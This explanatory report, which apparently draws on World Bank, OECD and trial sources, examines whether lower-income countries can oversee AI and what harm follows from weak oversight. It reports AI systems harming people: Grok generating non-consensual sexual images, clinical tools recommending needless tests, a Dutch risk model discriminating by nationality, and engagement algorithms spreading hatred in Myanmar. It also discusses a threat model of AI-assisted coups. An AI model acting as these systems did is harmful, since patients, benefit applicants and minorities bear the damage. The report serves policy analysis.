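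A shortage of money limits which complaints a regulator can pursue. Checking whether a company has registered its database takes a clerk an afternoon. Showing that a lender's model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men requires the lender's records, a statistician and possibly a court order. A poorly funded office will tend to check registrations, even if investigating discrimination would prevent more harm.

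### What officials report

The World Bank also surveyed senior government officials in 58 economies for its *World Development Report 2026*. About 43% of respondents in lower-income economies said a lack of policies, frameworks and standards was a key constraint.

The question was about what limited the government's own use of AI, not its ability to regulate companies. A tax office may hesitate to use a chatbot because it has no rules for protecting taxpayers' records, but that is little evidence of whether the telecoms regulator can supervise a foreign developer. The World Bank sent the survey to authorities in 129 economies, and fewer than half took part. Those with a functioning digital ministry were probably more likely to reply. The chart of these results covers 24 lower-income economies, so the 43% is about ten governments.

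In the same survey, governments reported which precautions they take with their own AI systems, such as checking for bias, testing security or telling citizens when they use AI. Those in lower-income economies generally reported fewer. Digital agencies, which often promote AI, answered the core questions, and the survey did not test whether the reported precautions were effective.

### Isomorphic mimicry

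Development scholars use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for a government copying the form of an institution that works elsewhere without the ability to make it work. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A country may, for example, have a data protection act, a commissioner and a website, but no investigators.

Governments have understandable reasons to pass AI laws they don't enforce. Foreign investors, lenders and trading partners can easily see whether a country has a law, but not whether anyone enforces it. Passing the law may bring aid or a trade deal, while enforcing it costs money and makes enemies. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) adds that many governments choose AI rules while they depend on foreign technology and are short of capital and effective institutions. These constraints make a ready-made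 foreign law attractive.

An unenforced law can be worse than no law. Patients may trust a product because they assume somebody has approved it. Honest companies pay to comply while their rivals ignore the law. A small regulator with fifty new duties may do all of them badly. The World Bank therefore advises countries with little regulatory capacity to start by using their existing laws and identifying the gaps in them.

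But some copied laws do become effective. Kenya passed a data protection act modelled on the EU's in 2019 and appointed its first commissioner the following year. By 2023 the commissioner was acting against a well-funded foreign company. Egypt passed its law in 2020, but its Personal Data Protection Center became operational only in late 2025. The World Bank argues in a blog post on data protection that the priority should now be to enforce existing laws and give regulators the money, skills and people to do so.

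It is therefore too early to dismiss every unenforced AI law as mimicry. Better signs are whether the government has assigned staff and a budget to enforce the law, and whether the regulator has acted against anyone powerful.

### Cases where existing laws worked

In 2023 a company in Senegal applied for permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The country's data protection commission refused because of privacy risks and later issued a directive limiting the use of biometric data at work. The company needed permission before using the system, so the commission did not have to discover it or prove that it had harmed anyone.

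In the same year, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. Worldcoin was more an identity scheme than an AI product, but the case shows that a young regulator can halt a foreign technology company's operations. Those operations were easy to find and stop because the company needed scanning devices and staff in Kenya. Still, it had scanned hundreds of thousands of people before the suspension.

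In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government used a 2012 cybercrime law and lifted the block five days later, after xAI had strengthened its safeguards. This is the clearest example of a government outside the rich world getting a developer to change a model's behaviour, though the Philippines may not have done so alone. Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok that month, and governments elsewhere were putting pressure on xAI.

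All three governments acted under laws that did not mention modern chatbots. The World Bank and the OECD both recommend this approach. The OECD argues that strengthening data protection, consumer and sector laws is often more feasible than passing a comprehensive AI law. Private citizens can use existing laws too. In early 2026, activists asked Kenya's High Court to stop the rapid introduction of AI without adequate safeguards, arguing that it threatened constitutional rights.

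These cases involved fairly simple evidence. Officials could understand an application to scan workers' faces, a queue for iris scans or a fake sexual image without evaluating a model. Detecting that a medical tool recommends too many laboratory tests is much harder, because someone must compare its advice with good local practice for hundreds of patients. The World Bank selected the cases as examples of success, so they do not show how often regulators fail or miss problems.

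### Italy's uncollected fine

Rich countries can also fail to enforce their laws. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the World Bank, the fine remains unenforced and the company has not deleted the data.

A company's physical presence can matter more to enforcement than the country's wealth. Worldcoin could not operate in Kenya without its scanners. Clearview collected its pictures from the internet and needed no equipment or office in Italy, which is far richer than Kenya and can rely on EU law.

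Skills are scarce in rich countries too. The World Bank cites a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which found that the country's regulators of competition, health, finance and communications all had limited knowledge of AI and coordinated too little. But rich countries can more easily hire consultants or train staff.

### Access to frontier models

To judge a frontier model's safety, a regulator has to examine the model, and if the model is hosted, it can do some of this as an ordinary customer. For the price of a subscription, a regulator's staff in Lilongwe could ask a chatbot a thousand medical questions in Chichewa and have local nurses grade the answers. The test could reveal many of the faults that matter most in a clinic, and it doesn't require the developer's permission.

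But an ordinary customer can't see how the developer trained the model, how often the developer detects misuse or what the model can do without its filters. The developer may also change the model after the test. To learn more, the regulator needs a legal right to information or the developer's cooperation. Chatham House finds that regulators generally lack the computing power to evaluate the most advanced models independently and rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access agreements.

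Trade agreements can also hinder oversight. Several, including a trans-Pacific agreement that includes Viet Nam, limit governments' power to require companies to disclose source code. Such a clause could prevent a regulator from examining an algorithm unless the agreement makes an exception. By contrast, the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area lets regulators inspect algorithms in the public interest if they protect confidential information.

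A regulator can examine an open-weight model's parameters without asking anyone, if it can afford the hardware. But hundreds of local companies may have changed the model in ways the original developer doesn't know about, and an evaluation of the published version would not cover all the modified versions.

### Technical evaluators

Even full access to a model is of little use to a regulator without people who can interpret the findings. Evaluating a medical chatbot requires a clinician who knows local treatment guidelines, speakers of the relevant languages, and someone who can design a test and analyse the results. Checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes different, rarer skills.

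In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to discuss these problems. The OECD, which helped organise the meeting, reports that most African countries have data protection, telecoms and sector regulators with relevant powers, but that their technical capacity to assess AI-specific risks remains limited. People with the right skills often move abroad. Responsibility for AI is also spread across ministries that are only beginning to coordinate.

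When the same AI model is used in agriculture, schools and hospitals, no single ministry may see the pattern in its faults. If the health ministry hears that a chatbot invents drug names and the agriculture ministry hears of one inventing pesticides, neither may realise that both errors come from the same model. Bangladesh has drafted a policy under which one data authority would coordinate and regulate AI across government, but that authority was not yet operational at the time of the *World Development Report 2026*.

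Cai and Guan argue that real inclusion of developing countries in AI governance depends on their ability to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and access computing power. They consider it comparatively easy to get these countries' names onto international declarations. Yet 118 countries, most of them developing, had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations.

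### Influence over foreign developers

A regulator that finds a fault in an AI product still has to get the developer to correct it. Its strongest threats are usually to fine the developer or block the product, and both are weak if the country's market is small.

Suppose a chatbot has 300,000 users in a country and 2% of them pay $20 a month. The developer earns $1.44 million a year there. If the government requires local tests that cost $2 million a year, the developer loses less by leaving than by complying. If it left, students, nurses and businesses would lose a useful service, and the government might get the blame.

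Even a large country can face this problem. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for violating consumer and data protection laws. Meta responded that it might withdraw from Nigeria, a market of more than 200 million people. A frontier AI developer could make the same threat, although this dispute did not involve a frontier model. A company that makes such a threat may be bluffing, since it would lose customers by leaving and might encourage a local competitor.

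The OECD lists only a few ways to influence AI companies based abroad, including taxes on local revenue and conditions on market access. A government has more influence over the hospitals, banks and ministries within its borders. It can bar a public clinic from using an untested chatbot even if it can't make the developer test it.

Foreign regulators may provide some of the oversight. California, where several leading developers are based, enacted 13 AI-related bills in 2025, and China has binding rules on generative AI. A safety measure that a developer builds into a model to satisfy its home government can also protect users in Malawi. But China's rules apply to services for people in China, and no foreign regulator has a duty to check whether a model works in a Malawian clinic.

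### Whether to put access before regulation

According to Chatham House, many governments in the Global South prioritize access to AI infrastructure, training data and computing power over making their own rules. This can be a reasonable choice. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people had electricity in 2023 and only about a quarter used the internet in 2024, so a government may prevent more suffering by spending extra money on power lines than on AI inspectors. Inspectors would also have little to do where few people use AI, and early rules could deter developers or lock in mistakes.

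The benefits of access can be large where experts are scarce. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year and gives 100 of them the wrong treatment. An unsupervised AI tool would reduce this to 70, and a supervised one to 50. If the clinic waits two years until supervision is ready, it will make 60 mistakes that the unsupervised tool would have prevented. Supervision would then prevent 20 more mistakes a year than unsupervised use, so it would take another three years to make up for the delay. The clinic would do best to start using the tool now and add supervision in two years.

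This argument depends on the tool being better than nothing. If the tool instead raises wrong treatments to 120 a year, immediate access causes 20 extra mistakes annually, and the clinic may not notice. The ministry can't know which case applies without testing the tool on some local patients. So even a government that cares only about getting the benefits quickly needs to do some testing.

The OECD argues that governments do not have to choose between regulation and innovation. It says that predictable rules reduce uncertainty for companies, while gaps in regulation can increase risks and undermine trust. The World Bank warns that a large, visible failure could damage trust in AI and slow its adoption for years. It says that voluntary standards alone are not enough because AI companies do not always have an incentive to build in safeguards.

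There is little evidence that weak regulation is already holding back adoption. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, which generally have stronger regulators. A scandal may reduce trust, but the survey can't show this. Worldwide, 70% of people thought AI needed more regulation, and India was the only country surveyed where a majority did not agree that regulation was needed.

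Much of the disagreement disappears if a government sets different rules for different uses of AI. Requiring a licence for every general chatbot could deprive a poor country of useful products, and a small regulator could hardly enforce it. It is much easier to require a local test before a public hospital relies on a diagnostic tool, because the government runs the hospital and can refuse to buy the tool. Putting access first is sensible when students use a chatbot to practise English, but not when software decides who gets medicine or food aid.

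## Does fast adoption with weak oversight lead to unsafe deployment?

Fast adoption with weak oversight makes unsafe use of AI more likely, but most lower-income countries still use too little AI for the harm to be widespread. Researchers have found imported tools poorly suited to local conditions and governments that buy surveillance systems with few checks on their use. They have much less evidence on how many people AI has harmed in poorer countries, or how many of them better oversight would have protected.

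### Calculating the oversight gap

A simple formula gives the length of the oversight gap, from wide use of a technology to working oversight, in a country that copies its rules from abroad:

gap = R + B − U

R is the number of years from the invention until the pioneering countries have sound rules. B is the number of further years the follower needs to build working enforcement. U is the number of years from the invention until wide use begins in the follower. If the gap is negative, oversight is ready before wide use begins. Both cases in the table are hypothetical.

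| Invented case | Wide use begins (U) | Pioneers have rules (R) | Extra years to build enforcement (B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | Year 40 | Year 25 | 10 | −5 years |
| Fast technology | Year 1 | Year 5 | 10 | 14 years |

The follower's regulators are ready for the slow technology in year 35, five years before they have much to regulate. They are ready for the fast one in year 15, when people have already used it without supervision for 14 years. The pioneers write their rules five times as quickly for the fast technology, but the follower still needs ten years to hire and train people who can enforce them.

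The 14-year gap depends on two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that wide use begins as soon as the technology arrives. If wide use takes ten years instead of one, the gap shrinks to five. The second is that the follower does nothing until the pioneers have finished. If it starts training inspectors at once and adopts the foreign rules when they appear, oversight works in year 10 and the gap is nine years. With both changes, there is no gap.

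However, ten years for enforcement may be too optimistic. Nigeria's medicines regulator took 29 years to become effective. If AI oversight took that long, the gap would be 24 years even if AI took ten years to come into wide use.

### Weighting the gap by use

A long gap matters less if people hardly use the technology during it. One way to account for this is to multiply the length of the gap by the average share of decisions that involve AI during that time. The result is measured in full-use years, each equivalent to a year in which every decision involves unsupervised AI.

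In the fast case, if AI's share of clinical decisions rises steadily from zero to 14% during the poorer country's 14-year gap, it averages 7%. Total exposure is then equivalent to about one year with AI involved in every clinical decision. A rich country with a three-year gap and AI involved in 60% of clinical decisions has an exposure of 1.8 such years. The poorer country's gap is almost five times as long, but its exposure is little more than half as large.

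This advantage disappears if each use is riskier in the poorer country. If a tool is twice as likely to cause harm there because it fits local patients badly, the expected harm per patient is slightly higher than in the rich country. If use doubles every two years, about half the exposure in a 14-year gap comes in the last two years, and a further two-year delay roughly doubles total exposure. A government can therefore notice little harm for years and still face a serious problem soon afterwards.

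### Tools that misjudge local conditions

The best-known example of a poor fit is the Nigerian clinical tool that ordered too many laboratory tests. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* says the tool had learned medical norms "more appropriate for Los Angeles than for Lagos". It cites *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024). Five of the same researchers later ran a larger trial, which had more mixed results.

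That trial, reported in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), covered 660 patient visits at two private clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. The researchers had written the model's instructions partly to discourage excessive testing. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently. For 491 of the visits, the physician later compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which one the AI had influenced.

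The table shows how often each plan included a test for three common conditions, and how many patients had an abnormal result.

| Condition | Health worker alone | Health worker with AI | Physician | Patients with an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

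The AI reduced unnecessary malaria tests but added tests for the other two conditions, without significantly increasing the number of cases found. The number of tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Before seeing any AI advice, the health workers already ordered far more malaria tests than the physicians did, so foreign medical norms were not the only cause of overtesting.

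The AI did little to correct more serious mistakes. Physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI had no significant effect on that figure. It reduced the share of plans that left out a necessary medicine from about 38% to 36%. The advice harmed no patients because the researchers never used it for treatment.

A regulator who saw only the paperwork would have had a much better impression of the tool. Health workers said that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Academic doctors who read the notes on 59 selected patients also clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had met those patients saw no significant improvement. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the physicians may have known better which treatments would work for these patients. In either case, an inspector who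 checks only records could approve a tool that improves notes without improving care.

Some failures abroad are easier to see than others. The World Bank describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training data. Nurses notice a rejected photograph at once. They are less likely to notice a large drop in accuracy like the one researchers found when they used data from Viet Nam to test a British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients.

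### A Kenyan trial without signs of serious harm

The strongest evidence that imported AI can be safe in a lower-income country comes from a trial in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years' medical training, to work with or without an AI assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Patients had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI.

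This result rules out frequent serious harm but not rare serious harm. If no serious harm occurs in about 4,700 consultations with AI, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, a national service with a million consultations a year could seriously harm about 600 people.

The trial clinics were also unusually well supervised. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice from cases that had triggered the system's most serious alerts, and judged 4.2% of the pieces at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Few clinics that adopt a chatbot on their own would have such a panel.

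Both trials cast doubt on the idea that letting a human overrule the AI is enough protection. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In the Kenyan cases with serious alerts, experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions to follow or reject the advice unjustified. Most of that advice was sound, so the clinicians' main mistake was probably ignoring good advice.

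### Governments that nobody checks

A government can also use AI against its own citizens. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance tools such as facial recognition, especially after political unrest, and that the tools then suppress further unrest. This is stronger evidence than the number of countries using AI surveillance (at least 75 in 2019), which includes democracies whose courts can restrain the police.

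The oversight gap is a poor measure of the danger from state surveillance because the regulator belongs to the same state that operates the cameras. A data protection office might be able to fine a shop for scanning customers' faces but have no power over the intelligence service. Years of staff training will not help if the government doesn't want the office to investigate.

Even when governments introduce a system for good reasons, they can later use it for other purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone-tracking technology developed for counterterrorism to trace people who might have caught the virus. Israelis could challenge this in court, but in countries without independent courts, a temporary measure like this may last much longer.

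### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has independent courts, a free press and an experienced data protection authority, but these did not prevent one of the best-documented cases of harm involving a government algorithm. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was one of the risk factors.

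Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021). Many had to repay large sums, sometimes because of small mistakes on a form. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

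The model was only part of the cause. Officials used it to help decide whom to investigate, but people applied the harsh repayment rules, and courts upheld them for years. Officials also targeted some families without using the model. A test of the software might have revealed discrimination by nationality but not the cruelty of demanding full repayment for a missing signature.

Strong institutions did eventually help. The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully. Counting from 2013, the oversight gap lasted about seven years, even though the regulator existed before the model did. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament then forced the state to compensate families. Victims of a similar system in a country with weaker institutions might never learn why officials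 had singled them out.

Repairing the damage has taken even longer. On 25 November 2026, a court held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions from three members of parliament to the government. The finance ministry also mistakenly compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to the news site NL Times (2026). Its article, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal*, cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC.

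### Fraud and cyberattacks

A country can suffer from AI that its own people hardly use. A criminal abroad can use a chatbot to write convincing messages in Hausa or Bengali, so weighting the gap by local use understates this risk. Such countries often have weaker defences too. Africa, for example, has about one fact-checking organisation for every 23 million people, compared with one for every 5 million in Europe, based on World Bank figures.

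There is good evidence that criminals use AI, but not that poorer countries suffer most from it. Bengio and colleagues say that its use in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are is limited. Much of their evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security teams, who can see misuse of the models their companies host but usually not attacks that use open-weight models. Criminals may also prefer targets in rich countries, where there is more money to steal.

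AI oversight is only one possible defence. A bank that replaces outdated software and calls customers before large transfers is safer whether or not the attacker uses a chatbot. If most of the damage comes from old software, a central bank with a few technical staff might do more good by inspecting banks' systems than by testing AI models.

### Harm from the least supervised country

Weak oversight in one country could endanger people in others, because criminals can choose to work where rules are lax. Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, for example, grew where police were weak or corrupt. They defraud people around the world, and chatbots now help their workers write to victims in other languages.

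But the compounds were already growing before ChatGPT existed, so a lack of AI rules can't have attracted them. The best remedy is probably ordinary policing. A provider of hosted models can also suspend a criminal's account wherever the criminal lives.

Location matters more with open-weight models because no provider monitors their use. But most of the computing power needed to run very large models is in the United States and China, so a group in a country with weak oversight might have to rent chips abroad. The foreign cloud company could then notice misuse, unless the group needs only a small model that runs on a laptop.

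### Could AI help someone seize power?

Some people who worry about AI-assisted coups expect the first ones in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Control of the most capable AI brings growing power over a country's economy, information and armed forces.
2. Countries that import this AI come to depend on it and can't easily change or replace it.
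3. The laws and company policies that restrict its use mainly protect people in the countries that produce it.
4. Courts, parliaments and journalists in many importing countries are too weak to stop its misuse.
5. A foreign company or government may gain from helping a small local group take power, for example in return for minerals or military bases.

If all five are true, such a group could seize power before anyone does so in Washington or Beijing. Others, including people in the countries that built the AI, could then copy its methods.

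Some evidence supports the third and fifth premises. When Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, it did not insist on the same protection for people elsewhere. Foreign companies have also helped undermine governments before. The United Fruit Company lobbied Washington against Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform threatened its plantations, and a CIA-backed force overthrew him in 1954. In 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

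The second premise is the weakest. Controlling an AI system gives someone little power if the army, tax office and broadcaster hardly use it. In most lower-income countries, soldiers still guard the armouries and officials still run the ministries, so anyone planning a coup needs many people's cooperation. Countries that produce frontier AI will probably automate their armies and governments first, so they could be at risk earlier despite their stronger institutions.

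Coups are also possible without AI. Soldiers have overthrown several African governments since 2020, so another coup in a country that uses AI would not show that it depended on AI. A provider could cut off a plotter who relied on its hosted model, although it might be unwilling to do so if its own government supported the coup.

AI seems more likely at present to help rulers keep power than to help new groups seize it. The evidence on imported surveillance supports the claim that AI helps rulers keep power, which requires only that the police use it. AI would more plausibly help new groups seize power if armies in importing countries bought large numbers of autonomous weapons, because a few people could then use force without persuading many soldiers to obey.

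### Reasons to expect limited harm

A lack of AI rules causes little harm where there is little to regulate. This weakens the argument in the essay *The AI governance gaps in developing countries* that developing countries will face the greatest risks from advanced AI because they lack rules for it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than two in every thousand people there used it.

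Low AI use gives people less protection when AI systems affect them without their choosing it, as can happen to applicants for food aid. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did. A government could adopt a similar system for millions of people in a day, even if few of them had ever used a chatbot.

Latecomers can also learn from other countries' mistakes. A benefits agency in Ghana, for example, can learn from a scandal elsewhere that it shouldn't use nationality as a sign of fraud. This works best for mistakes that aren't specific to one country, because people in Europe are unlikely to discover that a tool misjudges Ghanaian patients.

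Providers of hosted models can also protect customers everywhere at once, and some closed models are almost as safe in African languages as in English. But global companies don't always protect users equally in every country. Facebook, for example, protected users in Myanmar less well than users in some other countries.

In the mid-2010s, millions of people in Myanmar got their first mobile phones within a few years, and many used the internet mainly through Facebook. The company employed very few moderators who could read Burmese. Its algorithms, which chose posts that kept people engaged, helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The World Bank says this contributed to what United Nations investigators described as potential genocide.

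This severe case is the closest real parallel to the invented fast technology. However, it involved an older kind of AI than today's chatbots, and Myanmar's army carried out much of the violence. The World Bank cautions that researchers have not fully established how much such algorithms change people's political attitudes or behaviour. Local oversight was also unlikely to help, since the state itself was persecuting the Rohingya. Better protection would have had to come mainly from Facebook or from foreign governments able to pressure it.

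### The cost of waiting

Keeping AI out of clinics and schools until oversight is ready can also harm people. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), Indermit Gill says developing countries "must hurry" to use small, cheap AI tools adapted to local conditions.

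Several tools have produced large benefits. The World Bank describes Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message. Pupils who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained almost an extra year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each. If those gains held on a larger scale, delaying the tutor by one school year for 100,000 pupils would deprive them of nearly 100,000 years of learning in total. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560 each.

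The case is less clear in medicine, where mistakes are more dangerous. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same Kenyan clinic company, Penda Health, found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the later trial found no significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

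In a health service that treats a million patients a year, a one-year delay would therefore lead to about 5,000 avoidable treatment failures on the central estimate, though the effect could range from 13,000 more failures to 1,000 fewer. The assistant cost only about four cents per patient, so expense was not a strong reason to wait. A ministry might reasonably introduce such a tool while continuing to measure its results, but the trial does not justify introducing a different, untested one.

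### Why incident counts can mislead

The number of AI incidents recorded in a country depends on its journalists as well as its AI, so comparing countries' totals is an imperfect test of whether weak oversight causes harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, relies heavily on news reports. Its entry on the Dutch scandal, for example, draws on an article about a mother whose ordeal lasted nine years.

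An incident enters such a catalogue only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and publishes a report that the editors find. The table shows how this can distort a comparison between two invented countries with the same number of incidents.

| | Country with strong reporting | Country with weak reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed and connected to AI | 50% | 10% |
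| Reported, if noticed | 20% | 5% |
| Found by the catalogue's editors, if reported | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 1 |

The second country appears fifty times safer but is equally dangerous. Such a difference could arise if a patient doesn't know that a nurse used a chatbot, or if a hospital has no system for recording errors. Local newspapers may lack reporters who understand AI, and English-speaking editors may miss an article in Amharic. Low counts can also reflect low use, so they are not proof of hidden harm.

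Better oversight can make a country look more dangerous. If a new regulator requires hospitals to report AI errors, the number of recorded incidents will rise at first, even if the regulator prevents some harm. A researcher who compared recorded incidents across countries might conclude that oversight causes accidents.

Health research does not yet fill this evidence gap. The World Bank reports that of 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health tools, only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting. Just 17 provided causal evidence of effects on health, quality of care or efficiency. The Bank also says that evidence on whether cross-sector AI laws work is still emerging.

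The Nigerian and Kenyan trials compared care with and without AI, so neither measured the effect of oversight on harm. The Dutch case has no comparison group. Countries with strong regulators usually have better hospitals too, so fewer injuries there would not show that regulation prevented them. A better test would give similar clinics the same AI tool, vary how closely inspectors supervised them, and count injuries the same way at each clinic.

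## What could bring oversight to lower-income countries sooner?

Governments in lower-income countries can probably improve oversight fastest by setting conditions on the AI that public bodies buy and by sharing testing with neighbouring countries. Neither step requires a comprehensive AI law or a large new agency. International networks and supervised trials can train regulators but give them little power over foreign companies. Legal duties on AI providers could achieve more, though a small country can rarely impose them alone.

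Most of these proposals aim to shorten the time a country needs to build working enforcement. Nobody has measured how much time any of them would save. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established in 2025, counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found only limited evidence of how well they work.

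### Shared testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership did not change between the network's launch in November 2024 and July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member and the only lower-income country.

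Members of the international AI safety network compare methods and run the same tests in different languages, including the joint tests that found weak safeguards in Kiswahili. A member can influence which languages and risks the network covers, and its staff get practice in evaluating models. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also hoped the network would prevent fragmented rules that hold back innovation, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The first joint test covered Telugu even though India isn't a member, but a Canadian team reviewed the Telugu results, so Indian regulators got no practice.

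The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members renamed it and made Britain the coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name's emphasis on measurement may suit Kenya, since measurement includes testing whether a medical chatbot gives accurate advice as well as whether it could help build a weapon. However, the network can produce comparable scores without any government deciding which scores are too low.

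Countries outside the network can also get some of its benefits. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for independent evaluators, which explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep adequate records. France's institute published separate advice for evaluators with few resources. It recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then running a quick, cheap version to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. Zambia's health ministry, for example, could follow this advice without joining the network.

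Taking part in a joint test needn't be expensive, and it would cost far less than designing the whole exercise alone. The first joint test used about 700 prompts per language and two models, so each language had roughly 1,400 responses to grade. At three minutes each, one native speaker could grade them in about 70 hours. Checking translations, running the models and settling disagreements would take longer, but a small team could manage it.

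The network's main limitation is that it can't make a company fix anything. A Kenyan evaluator who finds a dangerous fault still needs a regulator with legal powers or a cooperative developer to get it fixed. Nine of the network's ten members are rich, so their interests tend to determine what it studies. After the Seoul meeting in July 2026, members planned to concentrate on AI agents, which matter less to a clinic that has just begun using a chatbot.

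### Standards in purchasing and law

Technical standards turn a vague principle such as "transparency" into steps that a company can follow and an auditor can check. According to the World Bank, standards bodies have published or are developing more than 800 AI standards. These standards include ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI risks inside an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's effects on people.

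The World Bank recommends that countries with weak regulators supplement their existing laws with voluntary standards, which can build good habits in companies and ministries. Experts have already written these standards, and companies can apply them before anyone is hurt. Governments can then make the most important ones compulsory. Peru, for example, requires public bodies that use AI to audit the digital security of their AI systems regularly and follow technical standards for protecting information. Texas instead rewards compliance by letting companies cite their adherence to a federal risk-management framework as a defence against legal claims.

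Public purchasing is the quickest way to make a standard binding, because a ministry can write conditions into its next contract. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain when a government AI system confused her husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners found thousands of similar mistakes. The contract for such a system could require the supplier to test name-matching on local records, let outside auditors examine the results and continue benefits while an official reviews a disputed case. American federal agencies must already assess the effects of high-impact AI continuously and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

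These conditions cost the state little to write but more to enforce, because someone must read the supplier's test results and be willing to reject a bad product. Suppliers will also add the cost of compliance to their prices, and small local firms may find an international certificate harder to afford than multinationals do.

A certificate can also give false reassurance. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages risk, so a supplier could meet the standard and still sell a chatbot that gives poor advice in Chichewa. Ministries should therefore also ask for local test results. The World Bank warns of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt standards without putting real protections in place.

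Poorer countries have little influence over what the standards require. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. Participation takes a lot of time, the procedures are hard for outsiders to follow, and large companies can send more experts. Unequal participation affects the standards because members have to decide what counts as "fair" or "safe". In December 2025 three international standards bodies promised to involve more kinds of people, but an engineer from a country such as Malawi would still need funding to attend meetings for three years.

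One remedy is to design standards with several levels, as the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* suggests. At the lowest level, a rural clinic might have to record every AI error and name a person who can switch the system off. At a higher level, a national hospital might also have to compare the system's advice with doctors' decisions. The clinic would then have a standard it could meet, but suppliers might treat the lowest level as sufficient everywhere.

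### Regulatory sandboxes

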